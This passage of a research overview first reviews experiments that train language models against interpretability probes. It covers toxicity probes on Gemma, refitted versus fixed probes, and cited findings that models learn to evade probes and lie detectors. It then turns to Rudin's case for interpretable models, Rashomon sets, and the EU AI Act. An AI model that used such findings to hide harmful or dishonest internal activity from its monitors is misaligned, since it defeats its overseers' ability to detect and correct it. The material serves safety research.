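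*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow the technique as a last step. The developer must not train the model to be more capable during or after that step, must run all safety evaluations on the earlier version, and must make that version equally available. This keeps one version that nobody has trained on the tools. However, most people may be using the later version, which those evaluations did not test, and the final training could introduce new faults.

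A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a way to avoid the problem by constraining what the model can learn. An automated process improves the model's written instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. At the end, people read the instructions and accept them, edit them or start again. People can therefore read what the model has learned, and nothing in the process rewards the model for hiding anything. But restarting many times until the instructions looked harmless would also select for instructions that only look harmless.

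### Toxic replies from a small model

Wehner and Fritz tested whether probes still work after being used in training. They chose toxicity because ordinary software can detect it in text, which gave them an independent measure of the model's behaviour. They used Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion weights that had not been trained to avoid toxic replies.

They fitted each probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic online comments. For the main experiment, they had the model write five replies to each of 10,000 comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also trained a model using a text classifier, instead of a probe, to pick the replies.

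Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The last two columns of the table give the post-training AUC of probes that were not used in training.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | Probes fitted before training | Probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the classifier's choices damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own choices did. If this result holds up, a developer can't protect a tool just by leaving it out of training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features a probe detects because it needs them to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones.

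The probes were also under fairly mild pressure. They chose between finished replies, so the model never received a direct signal about how to change its internal activity to lower a probe's score. In a second experiment it did. The researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments and minimised

prediction loss + λ · probability of toxicity according to the probe

with λ = 1. Without the probe, this training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With it, the share was 35%. The AUC of the single probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe after training without the penalty. New probes fitted afterwards reached 0.973, so the model's internal activity still distinguished toxic replies from others.

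These differences are small. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 comments, so 38% and 35% differ by three replies, and they ran each experiment only once. In a separate comparison, the same arrangement of ten probes with λ = 1 gave 37% instead of 35%. The classifier also had an advantage in the main experiment because the researchers used it both to choose replies and to measure toxicity.

Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether the main method removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the replies.

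### Fixed and refitted probes

Nanda expected that regularly refitting a probe during training would make the training more effective but also more dangerous. After training with a fixed probe, a developer can probably still fit a new one. Repeated refitting might make the model hard to probe at all.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares the two on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For harmful answers, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

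A probe gives each token a score z, which is positive if the model's internal activity looks harmful or dishonest. Training minimises

average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · drift

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum used to compute the average, and one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The drift term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. At each step, the model answers 16 prompts, the probe scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model. The probe stays fixed in one version, while in the other the researchers refit it to the model's new internal activity after every step. They also tried sets of 16 probes, all of which had to give a low score.

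With fixed probes, the probe part of the loss fell to zero, yet harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a clear case of the failure Mowshowitz warns about. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell much further.

Refitted probes also improved honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise expresses. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. When prompted to prove that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model made up evidence, while the trained model responded that the animal was real.

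The researchers chose which stage of training to report partly by its score on MASK, which probably makes these figures slightly too high but could hardly explain a rise of 28 points. The models also kept at least 95% of their average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The reduction in harmfulness is less impressive than the scores suggest, because the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Some answers changed the subject. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The researchers admit that a probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying a good one. Garbled text is harmless, but a company would not want to give it to customers. The honesty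 training did not have this problem.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models, to see whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable.

| AUC of a new linear probe | Before training | After training on one probe | After training on 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
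| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty on MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

New probes worked almost as well as before, which counts against Nanda's fear about refitting. But training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

The first three rows also come from an easier test than an audit. The examples were existing texts from the collections used to fit the probes, so the results show that probes can still separate harmful from harmless text when a model processes it. They don't show that a probe would catch the harmful answers the trained model still writes. In one of the trained Llama model's harmless recipes, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful idea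 remains detectable, but the probe may just be responding to the word.

The last row is the closest to an audit of the honesty training, because it uses the test on which honesty improved. Training hardly changed the new probes' performance on that test, but they were mediocre even before training. A lie detector with an AUC of about 0.7 would miss many lies or raise many false alarms.

### Changing what the data rewards

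Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested part of Goodfire's programme on larger models. They studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. They used tools to look for ideas that appeared more often in the preferred answers, so that they could predict and change what the data would teach.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the overall predictions closely matched how the model's features changed after training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). The tools also showed that some of the data rewarded answering unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

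To counteract such lessons, the researchers removed examples, changed the prompts, altered the model's internal activity during training, or adjusted the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ · score for the unwanted idea

Adjusting the reward worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests, across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Other unwanted behaviours were harder to remove. The researchers tried to stop the 8-billion-weight model from inventing web links on sensitive topics, recognising test questions, writing questionable fan fiction and flattering users who asked about physics. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Interventions against one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often affected others, such as emojis.

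One experiment did weaken a steering vector, a direction that the researchers could add to the model's internal activity to make it refuse more often. After they added it during training on the preferred answers, the same vector had less effect on the trained model. A vector recalculated after training was also weaker than normal, though by less. Adding the original vector to the rejected answers instead weakened it less.

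Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training can push a model to counteract an intervention that conflicts with what it learns from the data. This fits Goodfire's advice not to fight backprop, though most of the evidence for that advice, including this study, comes from Goodfire.

### Larger models, hidden behaviour and other tools

The two experiments that fitted new probes after training used models with at most 14 billion weights. Bhalla and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion, but they mainly tested whether they could change behaviour, not whether an auditor could still detect it afterwards. Training a leading model also takes far more steps than these experiments did, so small effects on an interpretability tool have more time to build up.

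Other research on probes has had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner, who found that language models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not some other types of probe. They also cite Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with lie detectors could produce honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

None of the experiments shows whether activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or circuits remain reliable after a developer trains on probes. Nanda lists the effect on activation oracles as an open question. Goodfire's plan to reserve some tools for testing depends on those tools remaining reliable.

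Every behaviour in these experiments was also visible in the model's output. Software can recognise a toxic reply, and MASK detects a lie by comparing it with the model's other statements. Training on internal activity would be most valuable for deception that doesn't show in the output, but then researchers would have no reliable examples to use to fit a probe, refit it during training, or check afterwards that it still works.

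## Should interpretable models be required where the stakes are high?

Developers decide whether an interpretable model is worth building, but their decision affects borrowers, defendants and patients, who have no say in it. Some researchers therefore want the law to require interpretable models wherever a mistake could do serious harm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

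### Rudin's case

Rudin objects to training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it. She argues that the second model must be wrong on some inputs, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead.

An explanation can also predict a model's answers well and still give false reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record, but not race. In the data Rudin describes, age and criminal record are both correlated with race, so a second model built to explain one of these models could match its predictions fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". That rule would mislead a defendant about how the decision was made.

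Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model. A person can explain a single decision, or one part of a model's behaviour, without replacing the model. A short description can also be exact, like the one-sentence description of the cat classifier that adds up 10,000 faint clues. Rudin would presumably call a model with a complete, short description interpretable already, so her objection applies mainly to models without one.

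She also denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest from more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules found by a learning algorithm had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

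- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences.

Short rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is an imperfect example, because its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore supports disclosure as much as it supports building models differently.

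Rudin proposes two possible laws. Under the stricter one, nobody could use an opaque model for certain important decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under the weaker one, anyone who introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She warns that the stricter law could discourage useful products if it applied too broadly.

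### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models. They study the set of all models that do almost as well as the best one, and name it after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently:

Rashomon set = all models f with L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

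Here L is the error on the training data and θ is how much extra error people will tolerate. If L is the share of wrong answers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. Suppose that every point in a country is within a kilometre of a post box. Any circle with a radius of one kilometre then contains a post box, so a district with room for four separate circles of that size must contain at least four. Similarly, a Rashomon set with room for many separate circles must contain many simple models.

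The size of the set is difficult to measure directly, but it is probably large if several very different learning methods score about the same on a dataset. A search for a simple model is then more likely to succeed.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why such sets are common in data about people. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on events after release, such as finding a job, so even the best model will often be wrong. This randomness makes a model's score on past cases a poorer guide to its score on new ones. For example, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, it is wrong 26% of the time, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. Complicated models then tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. An analyst who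 checks them on new cases will switch to simpler ones, and a larger share of these simpler models will be nearly as good as the best.

### Results on tables of data

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with credit records from the scoring company FICO. The task is to use 23 features to predict whether a borrower will default.

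| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model scores each group of features, such as missed payments, and then combines the scores. A decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72% accuracy. The accuracies in the table vary by about two percentage points between test samples, so the additive model's lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate. But the results give a bank no reason to choose the neural network. FICO had released the data for a competition in explaining opaque models, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well as an opaque one.

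These models have similar scores but use their inputs differently. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the boosted trees' error by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. So although an interpretable model can show a rejected applicant the true reason for its decision, another equally accurate model might have approved the loan.

Larger comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053, and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, scored 1292. The leader scored 1569, and a gap of 277 points means it should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83% of datasets. By September 2026 the top ten were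 all large pretrained models or automated systems, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of one of the competing models.

The rating counts wins and not their size, so the leader could win on most datasets by margins too small to matter to a bank. The benchmark also leaves out data that changes over time and keeps each dataset fixed. Rudin says the main benefit of interpretability comes from improving the data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data made a much larger difference.

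"Often match" is therefore a fair summary for noisy records about people, but "always match" would be wrong. Finding the simple model also takes work. Rudin's rule lists minimise

share of wrong answers + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search can be very slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train.

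### Does the argument extend to images and text?

A model that uses only a few items from a credit record is easy to read because people can name those items, such as missed payments. Rudin acknowledges that a short list of pixels would not be easy to read. For images, she recommends prototype networks, which compare photographs with training examples, but only the last step of their computation is readable.

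Many equally good models, together called a Rashomon set, exist for images too. Rudin and Zhong's team cites research on eye and skin images in which changing only the random starting point changed how the finished model behaved. But a large Rashomon set does not have to contain a simple model.

The cat classifier with one visible feature and 10,000 weak ones shows why. To come within one percentage point of the best model, a model needs about 6,400 of the weak features. Any 6,400 will do, so there are a vast number of good models, but none of them uses only a handful of features. A model that looks only at the ears falls about four points short. The assumption about post boxes fails here because no simple model is close to the good ones.

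The noise argument is also weaker here. People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so the labels contain little randomness. Rudin and colleagues accept that if a complicated function determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. They allow exceptions to their default of using interpretable models, including for tasks where nobody has a practical way to build one.

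For images, the measured loss in accuracy ranges from zero for a concept bottleneck that grades arthritis to 28 percentage points for one adversarially trained network.

Text falls in between. Words already mean something to people, so a spam filter can be a short list of words with a weight for each, but a model that answers questions can't be that short. Language models with readable circuits are still small and take a great deal of compute to run.

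### Would testing be enough?

Some philosophers argue that hospitals should judge a model by careful trials, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk. Medicine already depends on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

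They also question the usual lesson drawn from the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The model was right about patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who needed that care. Still, someone has to notice that the model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, and this is much easier if they can read the model.

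The best reply to the comparison with drugs is that an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's input can change with the scanner or the group of patients. A trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about how it will perform in the next than a drug trial would be.

A doctor may also do better with a slightly less accurate model if its reasoning is readable. Suppose an opaque model makes mistakes on 10 patients in 100 and a readable one on 12. If the doctor catches three of the readable model's mistakes and none of the opaque model's, the readable model leads to 9 wrong decisions instead of 10. But this depends on how often doctors catch such mistakes, and a plausible reason can persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

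Other philosophers object that "interpretable" has no precise meaning and that people want it for several purposes, such as safety and preventing discrimination. Each purpose may have a more direct solution. For example, an inspector can find out whether a bank's model disadvantages women by comparing its decisions about men and women with similar finances. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, which makes a general legal requirement hard to write.

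However, a direct test shows only what someone has thought to check. COMPAS scores don't take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it immediately if the model were a published list of rules.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that present explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations. The poor results of feature attributions on images support their view of these methods. Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but she would replace the model with an interpretable one, so their criticism doesn't count against her proposal.

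A model built to be readable might also help with things that testing covers poorly. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem when it prevents people from ensuring that a model will work in other settings, or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement. On that view, a hospital that can do both by other means has less reason to insist on a readable model.

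### A real sign of disease that nobody can see

The two sides disagree most clearly about a model that detects a real sign of disease too faint for any doctor to see. Such a sign is plausible, because neural networks could tell a patient's sex from the retina before ophthalmologists learned to.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The numbers below are invented, and both models raise the same number of false alarms.

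| Model | Ill patients found |
|---|---|
| Readable model | 80 |
| Opaque model that uses the faint sign | 90 |
| The same opaque model after new scanner software removes the sign | 60 |

Forbidding the opaque model means missing ten more ill patients in every 10,000 people screened. Training the network to ignore faint patterns could have the same effect, because the training may suppress signs of disease along with other faint patterns. But if the hospital relies on the opaque model and a software change removes the sign it uses, the hospital will miss 20 more ill patients per 10,000 than with the readable model. The opaque model therefore finds more ill patients overall only if the sign is missing less than a third of the time.

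Much therefore depends on how quickly the hospital notices. Counting missed cases is slow because those patients appear healthy until they develop symptoms. Even with complete follow-up, the hospital would need about 5,000 screenings, including about 50 of ill patients, to measure the share of ill patients it finds to within roughly eight percentage points.

For a faster check, the hospital could process the same raw scans with the old and new software and see whether the model's answers change. It could also run the readable model alongside the opaque one and look for a sudden change in how often they disagree. Neither check requires anyone to understand the sign, but both could miss a slow change in the patients.

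Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. A heat map could expose that shortcut because people can read the word. It would be much less useful for a faint signal, since a highlighted region would not show whether the signal came from the patient or the scanner.

A ban is hard to justify for a hospital that can carry out these checks. It is easier to justify for a hospital that can't, or for decisions such as credit and bail, where a readable model may be little or no less accurate. Rudin's weaker proposal would be useful in all of these cases. It would require the seller to disclose that the readable model finds 80 patients and the opaque one 90, so the hospital could weigh the difference against the risk.

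### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains neither of Rudin's proposals. Article 13 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Companies must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and hiring. Patients whose scans are read by a model would generally not have this right, because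 such models usually count as high-risk under a separate category for medical devices.

Neither article requires a particular kind of training. A company could train a network in the standard way, add a post-hoc explanation and argue that it has complied. "Clear and meaningful" describes an explanation people can understand, but the Act sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Rudin similarly complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

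An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first delay in the table affects employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other uses, according to the National Law Review.

| Duty | Systems | Original date | Date after the amendment |
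|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Most systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Apparently unchanged |

The last row is less certain. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter with the postponed duties. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in that chapter, so it is unclear whether a rejected loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.
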